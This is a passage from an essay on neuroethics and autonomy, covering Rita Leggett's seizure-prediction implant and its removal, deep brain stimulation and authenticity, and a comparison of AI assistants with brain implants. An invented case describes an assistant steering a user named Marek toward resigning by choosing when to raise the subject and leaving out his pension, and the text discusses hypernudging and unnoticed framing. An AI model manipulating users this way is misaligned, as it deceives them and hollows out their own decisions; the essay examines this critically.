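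The pattern of the warnings probably mattered as well. Patient 6 is recognisably Rita Leggett, the sixth person Gilbert reached, who has used the same phrases under her own name. Before the implant, Leggett had about three seizures a month, so she saw a red light only occasionally and could respond by going home and taking a pill. She also turned off the beep, which she found too loud. If Galvin was Patient 3, her light was red nearly all the time, and she could not take a pill for each of a hundred seizures a day. A light that is almost always red can't help someone choose a safe time for a bath, and mainly reminds her that she is ill.

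Because this comparison has only one woman on each side, nobody can separate these explanations from others, such as the women's 27-year age difference. Feeling in control also doesn't prove that a person is in control. Gilbert and colleagues read Patient 6's remark that nothing could stop her as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities, and they class her experience as a restorative form of self-estrangement, as they did with some of the DBS patients. The pills Leggett took were clonazepam, which doctors also prescribe for panic disorder, so they may have contributed to her calm.

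### Rita Leggett's device

Leggett was 49 when surgeons at the Royal Melbourne Hospital implanted the device in November 2010. By then, seizures had done her serious harm. She had once broken her jaw so badly in a fall that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. Gilbert recalled in the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* that before the trial, Leggett barely left the house and could not go to the supermarket alone.

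Her first warning came at the hairdresser's, when the light turned from white to red. She had time to get home and into bed. After that she took medication whenever the red light came on, and the seizures stopped. The Miami Herald reports two years without a seizure, but that can't include the first months, because the software had to record some of her seizures before it could predict any. She began to go out, tried online dating and married. "We were calibrated together", she told Kenneally. She left the handheld unit behind on her wedding day because it didn't go with her dress and she had a feeling she would be all right.

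By 2013 NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not find new investors. Mark Cook, who led the clinical study, has said investors were uneasy about a product that required opening the skull. When the company closed, Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give up the device.

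Gilbert went on interviewing one participant, Leggett, over six years. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report that the implant made her more able to act and gave that ability continuity, and that its removal left lasting traumatic harm. They call the break "agential discontinuity", and believe hers is the first reported case to follow the removal of such an implant. The term covers a change in how she could make decisions as well as grief for the device. Leggett had been able to decide to go out alone because she expected to know in time if a seizure was coming. After the removal, she had to make the same decision without that warning, and at first she doubted herself and wept for her lost independence. She also began to have seizures again.

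Her later history is less bleak than the term suggests. When Kenneally visited her in January 2020, Leggett cried as soon as they began talking about the device, and said she missed it. But she was free of seizures. She had learned to notice the fluttery feeling that comes before one, and would then take a pill, sometimes after asking her husband what he thought. Kenneally suggests that frequent seizures had once left her too foggy to notice such signs. By the removal criterion, Leggett is partly like the analyst who still works faster than before once the assistant is gone, because she had learned to do some of what the device did for her. She said that what she had gained was valuable and that she would love to have another implant.

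Galvin, by contrast, was greatly relieved when surgeons took her device out, but she was not the same person who had joined the trial. She had lost her confidence and no longer wanted to leave the house, and doctors soon prescribed antidepressants. She now knew how often she had seizures, and surgery could not undo that. It took her years to accept that her seizures would make working too difficult, though by 2023 she described a happy life of painting and photography in rural Tasmania.

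### Did the removal violate her rights?

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook write that the company robbed Leggett of new capacities when it removed the device, and they present this as potential evidence that it infringed her rights as a patient. According to the Miami Herald, they appeal to the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter does not bind an American company running a trial in Australia, so their appeal works better as an argument about what the law should protect. Ienca goes further and argues that if an implant can become part of a person's self, nobody should remove it without consent except out of medical necessity, any more than they would remove an organ.

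Accounts differ on how far the removal was against Leggett's will. The Miami Herald reports that she was forced to have the operation, and quotes the case report's statement that the company dismissed her objections. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) also describes the explantation, or surgical removal, as something she did not choose. In Kenneally's gentler account, everyone involved was sympathetic, the doctors let Leggett keep the implant for as long as possible, and she returned to the hospital for the operation with her husband beside her. Both versions could be true if Leggett went along with an operation she did not want because nobody offered her an acceptable alternative.

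One reply to the rights claim is that the participants consented to the trial. *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*, a later study of the trial's recordings, confirms that they all gave written informed consent before the trial began. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) accept that such consent can be valid but deny that it settles the matter permanently. People who agree in advance to give up an implant cannot yet know what living with it will be like, and by the end of the trial they may depend on it or feel that it is part of themselves. Zhao and Lin compare the earlier agreement to an advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want in future. Doctors do not normally enforce a directive against a patient who is still competent and has changed their mind.

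This seems a good answer for the operation itself. It is a weaker argument for keeping the device running, because a person's change of mind does not by itself oblige anyone else to provide a service. *Consent in flux* proposes that participants should be able to leave a study without giving up the implant, and with continuing support, which would be a new commitment for whoever has to provide it.

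The other reply is that an unsupported implant was unsafe. If a lead had broken or the site had become infected, there would have been no company to help. Both kinds of problem had already occurred among the 15 participants. The battery was designed to last three years, so it was near its end by late 2013, and the predictor might also have needed retraining. If Leggett had refused surgery, she would probably have kept the hardware but lost the warnings anyway. The comparison with an organ fails here because the implant depended on its manufacturer.

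Ienca's exception for medical necessity might cover Leggett's case. Defenders of the rights claim can answer that the removal was necessary largely for financial reasons, because a funded company could have replaced the battery. The argument is then about the duty to maintain a device after a trial rather than about the operation. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that sponsors and investigators had such a duty whether the implant was literally part of Leggett's mind or only supported a mind located in her brain. They think the first view makes the duty stricter, but the second is enough to establish it.

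The rights they invoke are contested. Ienca and others have proposed "neurorights", human rights written specifically to protect the brain and mind, including a right to psychological continuity. According to Zhao and Lin, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz objects that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. The evidence of psychological harm is also thin. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications and found that the few studies describing such harm mostly lacked a thorough psychological assessment from before the implant. Leggett's distress is well documented, but it is unknown how much of it came from losing the device or how often others would react as she did.

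*The ethics of explantation* separates two problems that arise when a trial ends. Some participants want their implant removed, and others want to keep it. NeuroVista's 15 patients included both. A rule that lets the sponsor decide when to remove a device could fail either kind of participant.

### When other implants stop

Ian Burkhart lost hand movement that an implant had restored, rather than a source of information. A diving accident in 2010 paralysed him from the shoulders down at 19. In a trial run by the American non-profit Battelle, surgeons implanted about 100 electrodes near the part of his brain that controls movement. A computer used the recordings to work out how he wanted to move his hand, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles. In 2014 he imagined closing his hand, and it closed. He eventually learned to play guitar solos in the video game Guitar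 Hero.

The funding ran out after seven and a half years, and surgeons removed Burkhart's implant in 2021. He called it a sad time, but The Star reports that two things made the loss easier: his scalp had become infected around the metal connector, and he had only ever been able to use the system in the laboratory, a couple of times a week. The ability he lost was arguably more dramatic than Leggett's, but he had never had it in daily life, whereas she had arranged a new life around hers. He too hopes to have another device.

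Stopping DBS can be physically dangerous. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which a few people with Parkinson's disease became severely ill after surgeons removed their stimulators. Their symptoms worsened sharply, their bodies lost control of functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and some nearly died in intensive care. In a trial of DBS for depression, one participant said removal took away the treatment she felt was keeping her alive.

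*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for the harm done when an experimental implant that was helping someone stops working. The old condition is likely to return, or the person loses a function the device had restored. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove the implant, such as when a battery runs down, an insurer declines to pay for a new one because the device is still experimental, or the manufacturer stops making compatible parts.

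## When is a choice that a device helped to produce still the person's own?

A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease had to choose between switching off his brain implant, which would take away an ability, and leaving it on, which would impair his judgment. Philosophers have since used his case to argue about what makes a choice someone's own.

### The Dutch patient

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who had received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

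Changing the stimulator's settings often ends mania of this kind, but no setting gave this man both movement and judgment. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that he had once had some scope for compromise between the two, but this shrank as his disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, able to move but manic. His doctors judged him competent to decide about his treatment while the stimulation was off. He chose the ward and was legally committed there in accordance with his wishes.

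Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision took away the man's capacity to make further ones. He compares the decision to an advance directive, but notes that this patient lost capacity at once and could regain it whenever somebody turned the stimulator off, whereas someone with Alzheimer's disease loses it gradually and permanently. Glannon concludes that the doctors should offer to turn the stimulator off later and ask the patient again, unless he had competently refused such interruptions.

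Despair at being bedridden may have distorted the man's choice, but Glannon replies that even depression does not by itself remove the capacity to decide, and that the man showed no obvious impairment. Other people would have chosen differently. Freud, for example, refused anything stronger than aspirin for his painful mouth cancer until near the end, because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly.

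An account of ownership has to cover both the man's decision to resume stimulation, which he made with a clear mind, and what he wanted while manic. It may count the decision as his own but not the manic wishes.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that wanting the cigarette is a first-order desire. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt called someone who does not care which desires move them a "wanton". On his account, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. Gerald Dworkin also based autonomy on the ability to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them, but he required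 the reflection to be free of manipulation.

The Dutch patient's decision meets Frankfurt's condition easily. He wanted to be able to move, he knew what he would have to give up, and he was willing to act on that desire. His manic wishes are harder to classify. If he followed each impulse as it came, he was close to being a wanton. But if he wanted his grand plans to drive him, he met the condition while manic too, because Frankfurt did not require a second-order volition to have any particular origin.

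The account works well when a patient rejects what the device makes them want. The Amsterdam woman plainly did not endorse her sexual desire, which she felt belonged to someone standing next to her. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses a 70-year-old man with a similar side effect, who regretted his behaviour each time the urge had passed. It then considers a hypothetical patient who has the same urges under stimulation and approves of them.

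### When the device produces the endorsement

Stimulation that alters a person's mood may also alter the standards by which the person judges that mood. Apathy is an especially difficult case. If stimulation makes a patient apathetic, she may agree to continue it because she no longer cares what it does to her, so her consent would be partly an effect of the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues would give such a preference much less weight, especially if she says something different with the device off. Asking her to reflect harder does not solve the problem, because she would be reflecting under the same stimulation.

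The philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope had already raised a related objection, which Pugh and colleagues discuss. If someone is trying to work out which of her desires are authentic, it doesn't help much to tell her that the ones she endorses after careful reflection are, because she first needs to know whether she can trust that reflection.

With DBS, doctors can partly address this problem by asking the patient twice. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking for a patient's treatment preference with the stimulator on and again with it off, allowing time for the effect to change. If the answers match, the doctors can go ahead. Their fictional patient Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she wants the simpler operation, which would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels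 able to face the harder operation that might remove it. She is legally competent both times, so her doctors have two competent but conflicting preferences. The Dutch patient's doctors didn't face this difficulty because he was competent only with the stimulation off.

Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to settle a conflict like Ruth's. Doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her earliest. They could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states. Showing Ruth her own reasons is the most thorough option, but she will always read them with the stimulator either on or off, so there would be what Meier and D'Sa call "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to compare them.

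Doctors also can't simply prefer the answer Ruth gives with the stimulator off, because a device can become part of who someone is over time. Meier and D'Sa allow that a preference voiced under stimulation may sometimes be the authentic one. Lea, who felt that DBS had put her back in charge of her life, would probably agree.

### How the desire arose

Some philosophers consider where a desire came from as well as what the person thinks of it now. John Christman asks, roughly, whether the person would have resisted the way the desire developed if they had paid attention to that process and reasoned without self-deception. Alfred Mele focuses on values acquired in ways that bypass a person's ability to control their own mental life. In a standard example, brainwashers give a kind person cruel values overnight. She then acts on them wholeheartedly, but most people would hesitate to call those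 values hers.

The Dutch patient's decision also counts as his own on these accounts. A wish to get out of bed needs no special explanation, and he weighed it against the alternative while lucid. His manic desires look more like the brainwashed person's, since the current produced them in a way that bypassed his judgment. But Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, and this man asked for the stimulation knowing what it would do. The exception can't cover his debts, which came before that decision. It may not cover his later desires either, because on Glannon's reading he accepted the mania to get relief and was not trying to acquire new desires.

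Pugh and colleagues argue that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that cohere with one another over time. On this view, even a radical change can be authentic if it makes sense in light of something the person already valued. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to be generous by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought was a bad way to die. A brain stimulator that made him generous overnight would not have given him a reason to change that drew on his existing values.

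The strongest objection is that this gives too much authority to the past. Pugh and colleagues discuss a challenge from Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who hold that authenticity depends on the present self. After decades of OCD, more obsessions might fit a patient's life story better than recovery would, yet losing them may suit the patient's real self. Pugh and colleagues reply that people can reject parts of their own history, and that authenticity depends on how the patient values those experiences. This answers the challenge for someone who has always hated the compulsions, but it helps less with Adrian, who fell ill at 13 and had few adult values that the illness had not affected. Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy answer for someone with two coherent sets of values, since any reason for choosing between them would come from one of the sets.

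Another question is which influences should count as distorting. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and John Danaher has argued that much everyday behaviour is automatic habit. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes even a brainwashed person as autonomous in planning and carrying out her actions, though not as morally responsible for them. In that limited sense, a manic man who skilfully negotiates a loan is also autonomous.

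### Kraemer's dilemma

In *Authenticity or autonomy?*, the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer (2013) argued that DBS had forced the Dutch patient to choose between autonomy and authenticity, which usually go together. She used "autonomy" to mean his mental competence and "authenticity" to mean his feeling of being himself rather than alienated. He was mentally competent only when the stimulation was off, but he felt less alienated when it was on.

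He may not have chosen the ward in order to be himself. Glannon reads his choice as the lesser of two evils, and a man can prefer mania to lying in bed without feeling that his manic self is the real one. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* also objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

The dilemma also depends on treating authenticity as a feeling. If it means coherence with long-held values, as it does for Pugh and colleagues, a man could feel fully himself while manic and be mistaken. With stimulation off, he might feel like a stranger in his own body but still judge by the values he had always held. He would then be authentic and competent at the same setting.

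A published reply, quoted in *deep-brain stimulation (DBS) treatment compromises a person's decision-making competence* (2013), rejects Kraemer's definition of autonomy and holds that competence and authenticity are both necessary. A doctor who checks only for competence has therefore not established that a patient is autonomous. This is a better definition, but doctors could not have used it to decide what to do for the patient Kraemer describes. They had to choose a setting, and if Kraemer is right about how the patient felt, he lacked one of the two requirements at each.

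### Life stories and other people

The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that people constitute themselves by understanding their lives as stories. As Goddard explains in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"*, Schechtman requires that people be able to explain why they do what they do and that the explanation fit the basic facts. Schechtman argues that a patient whose values have changed abruptly under DBS may be unable to meet both requirements. If he admits that the device caused his new motives, he cannot explain how his actions follow from his own plans, but if he denies it, he gets the facts wrong.

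The Dutch patient can truthfully explain that he made his decision because he could not bear to be bedridden. He is less able to explain his manic wishes, but he need not leave them out of his story. He could say that he chose to live this way and knew what it would involve.

Françoise Baylis agrees that identity takes the form of a story, but thinks that other people help to write it. In *I Am Who I Am* (2013), she argues that the claim that DBS threatens identity is false if it assumes that identity stays fixed, and trivially true if any dramatic event would count as a threat. She also calls the claim misdirected, because the real threat comes from discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people. According to Zawadzki's *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), Baylis is worried about changes that infringe patients' autonomy by upsetting the balance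 between how they see themselves and how others see them.

Goddard also draws on work by Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker on autonomy competences, the abilities people use to run their own lives, such as reflecting on themselves and explaining themselves to others. On her relational account, doctors and families should ask whether deep brain stimulation fosters or hinders these abilities. In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues extend relational agency to the devices themselves and warn that a closed-loop stimulator for a psychiatric illness could take the patient out of the loop of control.

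The relational view gives more weight to the circumstances of the Dutch patient's choice. Mania damaged his ability to reflect, and being bedridden would have limited what he could do and whom he could see, to an extent that depended partly on the nursing home. If he chose the ward because he expected to lie alone in a room all day, better care might have changed his mind. The choice was still his, but other people were partly responsible for how bad the alternative was.

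Relational theorists also deny that people must be free of inner conflict to be autonomous, which seems right for someone choosing between two bad options. Their difficulty is deciding how much say other people should have in whether a choice is a person's own. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) warns that patients can feel alienated when others try to impose values on them. Janet lost friends when she began to speak plainly after DBS. If her frankness were hers only when her friends recognised it, it would have stopped being hers when they disapproved.

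### The device as part of the person

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can become part of someone's mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they saw no reason to deny that he already had a belief about the address before he looked. The notebook is available and reliable, and Otto automatically trusts what it contains, which he consciously accepted when he wrote it down. They were less sure that this earlier acceptance was essential for belief.

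Clark has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) holds that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, a choice can be a person's own even if some of the thinking behind it took place in a well-integrated tool.

The argument fits Rita Leggett, who relied on her implant for information, much better than it fits the Dutch patient. His stimulator stored nothing for him to consult, and it changed the brain he was thinking with. Even if the argument could be stretched to make a reliable device under his skin part of him, part of a person can still interfere with that person's choices. Otherwise the mania would be his own as well, and so would any desire that a brain tumour produced.

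Critics also reject the argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse its defenders of confusing being closely causally linked to a mind with being part of it. Robert Rupert thinks it is enough to say that a mind inside the head makes heavy use of tools outside it. Kim Sterelny's objection is more serious for the question of whether a choice is the person's own. Other people can tamper with outside resources more easily than with memory, so a sensible person stays on guard when using them. Clark and Chalmers require the person to trust the resource automatically, which is in tension with the scrutiny needed to endorse a choice. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote it, but an assistant's user is often trusting sentences that a company's software has just produced.

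### An assistant's plan to leave a job

Marek, an invented hospital pharmacist, complains to his assistant after a bad shift. It asks whether he wants to know what other hospitals pay, and he says yes. Over the next six weeks, with his approval each time, it updates his CV, works out how long his savings would last, and applies for two jobs. When one hospital offers him a job, the assistant accepts with his approval and drafts a resignation letter, which he reads and sends. He has agreed to every step, but neither he nor the assistant has asked whether he wants to leave.

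Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, distinguishes direct interventions, which physically change mental states and bypass a person's mental faculties, from indirect ones, such as a talk with a friend, which work through those faculties. The assistant's influence on Marek was indirect, because he read and considered everything it gave him. But an adviser that chooses which facts to present and when can still steer someone who weighs each fact sensibly.

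| Account | The resignation is Marek's own if | What one would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | He wants his wish to leave to be what moves him | Whether he has thought about leaving as a whole, and not only about the next step |
| Historical | He would accept how the wish developed if he could see it | What the assistant showed him, what it left out, and why |
| Narrative and relational | He can explain the decision truthfully, and the assistant has supported his ability to make it | What he tells his wife in his own words, and whether he talked to her before sending the letter |
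| Extended mind | The assistant is a well-integrated and trusted part of his thinking | Whether the plan came from something he had already accepted |

The accounts disagree once the case is described in more detail. Suppose Marek decided two years ago to leave when his daughter finished school, and the assistant kept his note. She has now finished, but he has grown fond of his new team and is no longer sure. He approves the steps while half watching television. He formed the wish to leave in an unobjectionable way, and the note is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. Yet he no longer stands behind the wish, so on Frankfurt's account the resignation is not fully his.

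Suppose instead that Marek had never thought of leaving before that shift. The assistant raised the subject on evenings when he was tired and left out the pension he would lose. By the sixth week, he was certain that he wanted to leave and glad to have that desire. This meets Frankfurt's condition, but Christman's test depends on whether Marek would object if he saw how the assistant had persuaded him. The extended-mind view is least helpful here. If automatic trust is enough, the plan counts as part of his thinking precisely because he did not check it, but if he must also have accepted its contents earlier, it does not count.

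In this second version, how Marek reached his decision seems to matter more than how certain he is, because the way the assistant presented the facts may have made him certain. Someone can correct this by showing him the pension figures and the record of the conversations. If he still wants to go after thinking it over, he has a much better claim that the decision is his own. Telling Ruth that the stimulator lowers her mood would not help in the same way, because her mood will stay low until her doctors turn the device off.

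Meier and D'Sa's check would be harder to use on Marek. He could pause the assistant for two weeks before sending the letter and then ask himself again, but he would still remember six weeks of salary comparisons. The check has a milder form of this problem with DBS, because patients remember what they said in the other state. Meier and D'Sa rule it out for electroconvulsive therapy and magnetic stimulation, whose effects last too long after treatment. An assistant's influence may persist in a similar way. Marek could write down his own reasons for leaving before he reopens the plan, though some of them may already have come from the assistant.

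## How far is an AI assistant like a brain implant?

Marek's assistant influenced him through text he read, while Ruth's stimulator influenced her through current in her brain. The table compares an AI agent like OpenAI's dots with a closed-loop stimulator on this and nine other features. The last column shows how each difference affects the worry that users' choices are no longer their own.

| Feature | Closed-loop stimulator | AI assistant | Worry about the assistant |
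|---|---|---|---|
| Route of influence | Current in brain tissue | Words, drafts, defaults and actions | Weaker, with exceptions |
| What it measures | Electrical activity near the electrodes | Messages, files, purchases and past conversations | Stronger |
| Who sets the target | The clinician, with the patient's agreement | The user sets the task, and the provider shapes general behaviour | Mixed |
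| Speed of the loop | Moments, with no pause for the user | Seconds in a chat, hours or weeks in the background | Weaker |
| Consent | To a particular treatment, after discussion | To terms of service, then to permissions and single actions | Stronger |
| Professional supervision | Repeated clinic visits | Usually none | Stronger |
| Off switch | Works, but symptoms may return | Works at any time | Weaker |
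| User's condition beforehand | Serious illness, usually after other treatments failed | Often no illness | Mixed |
| Provider's incentives | Selling a regulated device through clinicians | Subscriptions and continued use | Stronger |
| Scale | Tens of thousands of DBS patients by 2018 | 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | Stronger |

The signal from a patient's electrodes carries little information about why she feels low. An assistant connected to her email may have the whole history of a quarrel with her sister. This extra information makes the assistant better able both to help her do what she values and to steer her.

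AI assistants involve less informed consent and less supervision than brain implants. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of internet users agreed to terms of service they had not read. A clinician who sees a patient becoming manic can change the implant's settings, but nobody is responsible for noticing that an assistant has spent six weeks talking Marek out of his post. Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers, much as professions certify human ones. Certification could catch a badly designed product but might miss one that suits most people and harms a few.

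An AI assistant is easier to turn off than a brain implant, because closing an app does not bring back a tremor. But knowing when to turn it off can still be hard. Tesink and colleagues point out that a patient and a doctor may both be able to turn off a closed-loop device without being able to tell when they should, because neither can see what the software has decided or predict its effects. An assistant's user can be unable to tell for the same reasons.

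Before she had DBS, Lea's OCD already prevented her from making many of her own choices. A healthy user has fewer lost abilities for an assistant to restore, so the same risk to autonomy is harder to justify. But healthy users may notice a change in themselves more easily, at least if they remember deciding things without the assistant.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher acknowledged that a few profit-seeking companies controlled much of this technology and might arrange users' options to suit themselves, but he thought critics exaggerated the danger. He wrote that the Church had pervasive influence over Europeans' options for centuries, and that it is easier to find out who is responsible for an abuse when only a few companies are involved. But somebody has to notice the abuse first. Clinicians adjust stimulators one patient at a time, and *Brainjacking in deep brain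 stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of people treated with DBS in the tens of thousands. A slight change in how ChatGPT presents options could reach far more people at once and be too small for any one of them to notice.

### Advice, defaults, drafts and framing

Many people would say that the first row of the table matters more than the other nine, because stimulation bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas an assistant usually offers reasons, which the person can reject. Erler and Müller point out that users can override an AI adviser, or follow it only after considering its justification. They conclude that human and AI advisers raise the same issues about autonomy.

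The important distinction is whether a technology influences a person by giving her something to consider, and some implants do. Rita Leggett's implant warned her and left the decision to her. Erler and Müller describe two imaginary devices, one that stimulates the brain to improve attention and another that tells its user when her attention has wandered. Only the second gives its user something to consider. An AI assistant's explicit recommendation does too, but much of what assistants do is harder to classify.

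A default takes effect when the user does nothing. If an assistant books the usual hotel unless the user objects, the user can object, but nobody has given them a reason to choose that hotel. Danaher discusses this kind of influence as nudging, which means arranging options so that people tend to pick a particular one, as when a canteen puts healthy food at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the AI version hypernudging, because software can keep rearranging the options as it learns what a person responds to. Danaher considers the difference between nudging and hypernudging one of degree.

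*Human autonomy with AI in the loop* applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of self-control to AI systems and describes recommender systems as possible "mechanisms of remote control". Who is in control seems to depend on who set the default. An assistant that declines Friday meetings because the user decided last month never to take them is carrying out the user's decision. If the provider chose that default, the provider is treating the user's inaction as agreement.

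A ready-made draft need not contain reasons either. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses generative AI that acts before its users take the initiative themselves, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which can write the first draft of an email or presentation. Ines had decided nothing when she saw the draft, so she could only ask herself whether it sounded fine. If she had already decided to refuse her brother and wanted help with the wording, she could have compared the draft with her decision.

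The philosopher Evan Selinger also objects that some messages matter because the sender was thinking of the recipient at the time. Danaher takes this objection more seriously than the complaint that automated messages are deceptive. A text saying that someone has arrived safely is just as useful if software sends it, but a reply to a brother about their father would probably mean less to him.

Framing is harder still to reject, because the user may not notice it, as Marek did not notice that his pension never came up. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, defend a theory that calls AI's role at this stage System 0, because it comes before fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They contrast it with Shaw and Nave's System 3, an AI that supplements or replaces a person's thinking and can lead to "cognitive surrender". People who surrender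 a decision have stopped reasoning about it and might realise that they have, but Marek was still reasoning about his. Experiments can measure how often this kind of framing changes people's minds.

The claim that assistants offer reasons a user can reject is therefore true of open advice, only partly true of defaults and drafts, and hardly true of framing that nobody notices. Even when framing goes unnoticed, new information can undo much of its effect, as it could for Marek but not for Ruth.

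### Are automatic habits any different?

Danaher also defends assistants by comparing them with habits. Critics object that an assistant lets people act without immediate, conscious intention, but people often do this without software. A practised driver no longer thinks about each movement, and someone whose partner says "I love you" may say it back automatically. If an automated message is objectionable because it lacks conscious intention, so is the automatic reply. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. Because people already live with what the critics fear, he thinks the paradox weakens some of their objections but doesn't refute them.

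Danaher considers three replies. Critics could accept that habits are just as bad, but then their complaint is about thoughtlessness rather than assistants. They could say that people have more control over their habits, but Danaher answers that many habits also come from outside, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Or they could trust habits more because habits have deeper biological and cultural roots, but that won't satisfy anyone who wants an explicit justification.

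In *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, a reply in *Neuroethics*, Bauer and Dubljević (2019) deny that there is a real paradox. They argue that a large amount of internal automaticity is good because it is essential to people's sense of autonomy, and that the same is not true of external automaticity.

Danaher's argument depends on internal and external automaticity being roughly equivalent, so that whatever is wrong with one is wrong with the other. Bauer and Dubljević have to assume that people's sense of autonomy depends on their habits but not, in the same way, on external automation. People plausibly do need habits, since someone who had to plan every movement would have little attention left for deciding anything. The claim about external automation is weaker, because Leggett's sense of being able to run her life came to depend on software that monitored her for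 seizures without her having to think about it. A sense of autonomy is also a doubtful test of autonomy, since a manic patient may feel entirely in charge.

A better reason for treating assistants and habits differently is that other people can change an assistant much more easily. A boss may benefit from an employee's automatic deference but can't rewrite it overnight, whereas a provider can change an assistant's behaviour for all its users in one update. This is a version of the reply about control, and Danaher's point that habits also have outside origins does not answer it.

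The two kinds of automaticity can also combine. Danaher accepts that it is a serious problem if deferring to an assistant itself becomes automatic, because the user then no longer has a considered reason even for trusting it. His reassurance also depends partly on what assistants were like in 2018. He wrote that they mainly replaced mental effort and left people to choose among the options, which is less true of a dot that works overnight.

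### Part of the user, or a separate agent?

Bauer and Dubljević assume in their reply that we can distinguish what is internal to a person from what is external. The distinction is less obvious with a closed-loop implant, and Tesink and colleagues argue that a person's rights may depend on it.

Their imaginary patient, X, has a device that treats depression. She agreed to stimulation that would act on her serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants had, and she knew that the device would adapt. After several months, the software starts to stimulate her brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive. Tesink and colleagues argue that her consent did not cover the change. They compare her to a patient whose consent to the removal of an ovarian cyst does not cover a second procedure that the surgeon decides on during the operation.

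It is harder to say who infringed X's rights over her own mind, such as the right to mental integrity. People usually hold these rights against other moral agents, so lightning that sets off a seizure violates nobody's rights. The designer had little control over what the software later learned, and the doctor didn't choose the new stimulation and may not have known about it. The remaining candidate is the device, which Tesink and colleagues assume for the sake of argument has a minimal kind of moral agency. This requires it to act autonomously, interact and adapt, but not to be conscious or open to blame. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this.

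If the device is a separate agent, it has infringed X's rights much as another person might. But if it helps produce so many of her thoughts and actions that nobody can distinguish its contribution from hers, it could count as part of her own agency. The euphoria would then infringe her rights no more than an unwanted memory does. Tesink and colleagues also describe hybrid agency, in which X and the device sometimes act as one and sometimes separately, so her rights depend on which was happening at the time. They doubt that X and the device could share an intention in the usual sense, because X does not know what the device is about to do.

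The doctor's responsibility also depends on whether there is a separate agent. A doctor who knowingly lets such an agent keep infringing X's rights may be complicit. Without one, there is no infringement to be complicit in, though the doctor may still have been negligent.

On the one-agent view, the more deeply a device is involved in someone's thinking, the less her mental rights protect her from it. Tesink and colleagues recognise that rights alone could protect people too little, and suggest that other safeguards may be needed. One could also question whether the designers can be disregarded so easily, since they chose to release a device that could depart from the treatment plan.

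An assistant is easier to distinguish from its user than an implant is, because it runs on a company's computers and much of its influence arrives as messages. Mental rights may not apply to it if they cover only physical changes to the brain. But one definition that Tesink and colleagues quote refers to interference "through non-rational means", which could include hidden manipulation. If taken literally, OpenAI's slogan that dots are an extension of the user would support the one-agent view and so weaken a user's complaint against dots. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI as part of the self, describes a coupled unit of human and AI with "reciprocal constraint" between them, whereas X could do little to constrain her device.

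Tesink and colleagues doubt that an implant could always wait for a doctor's approval, because it may need to stop a seizure before the doctor can respond. An AI assistant nearly always has time to wait for an answer, so its designers can require it to.

### When a third party has control

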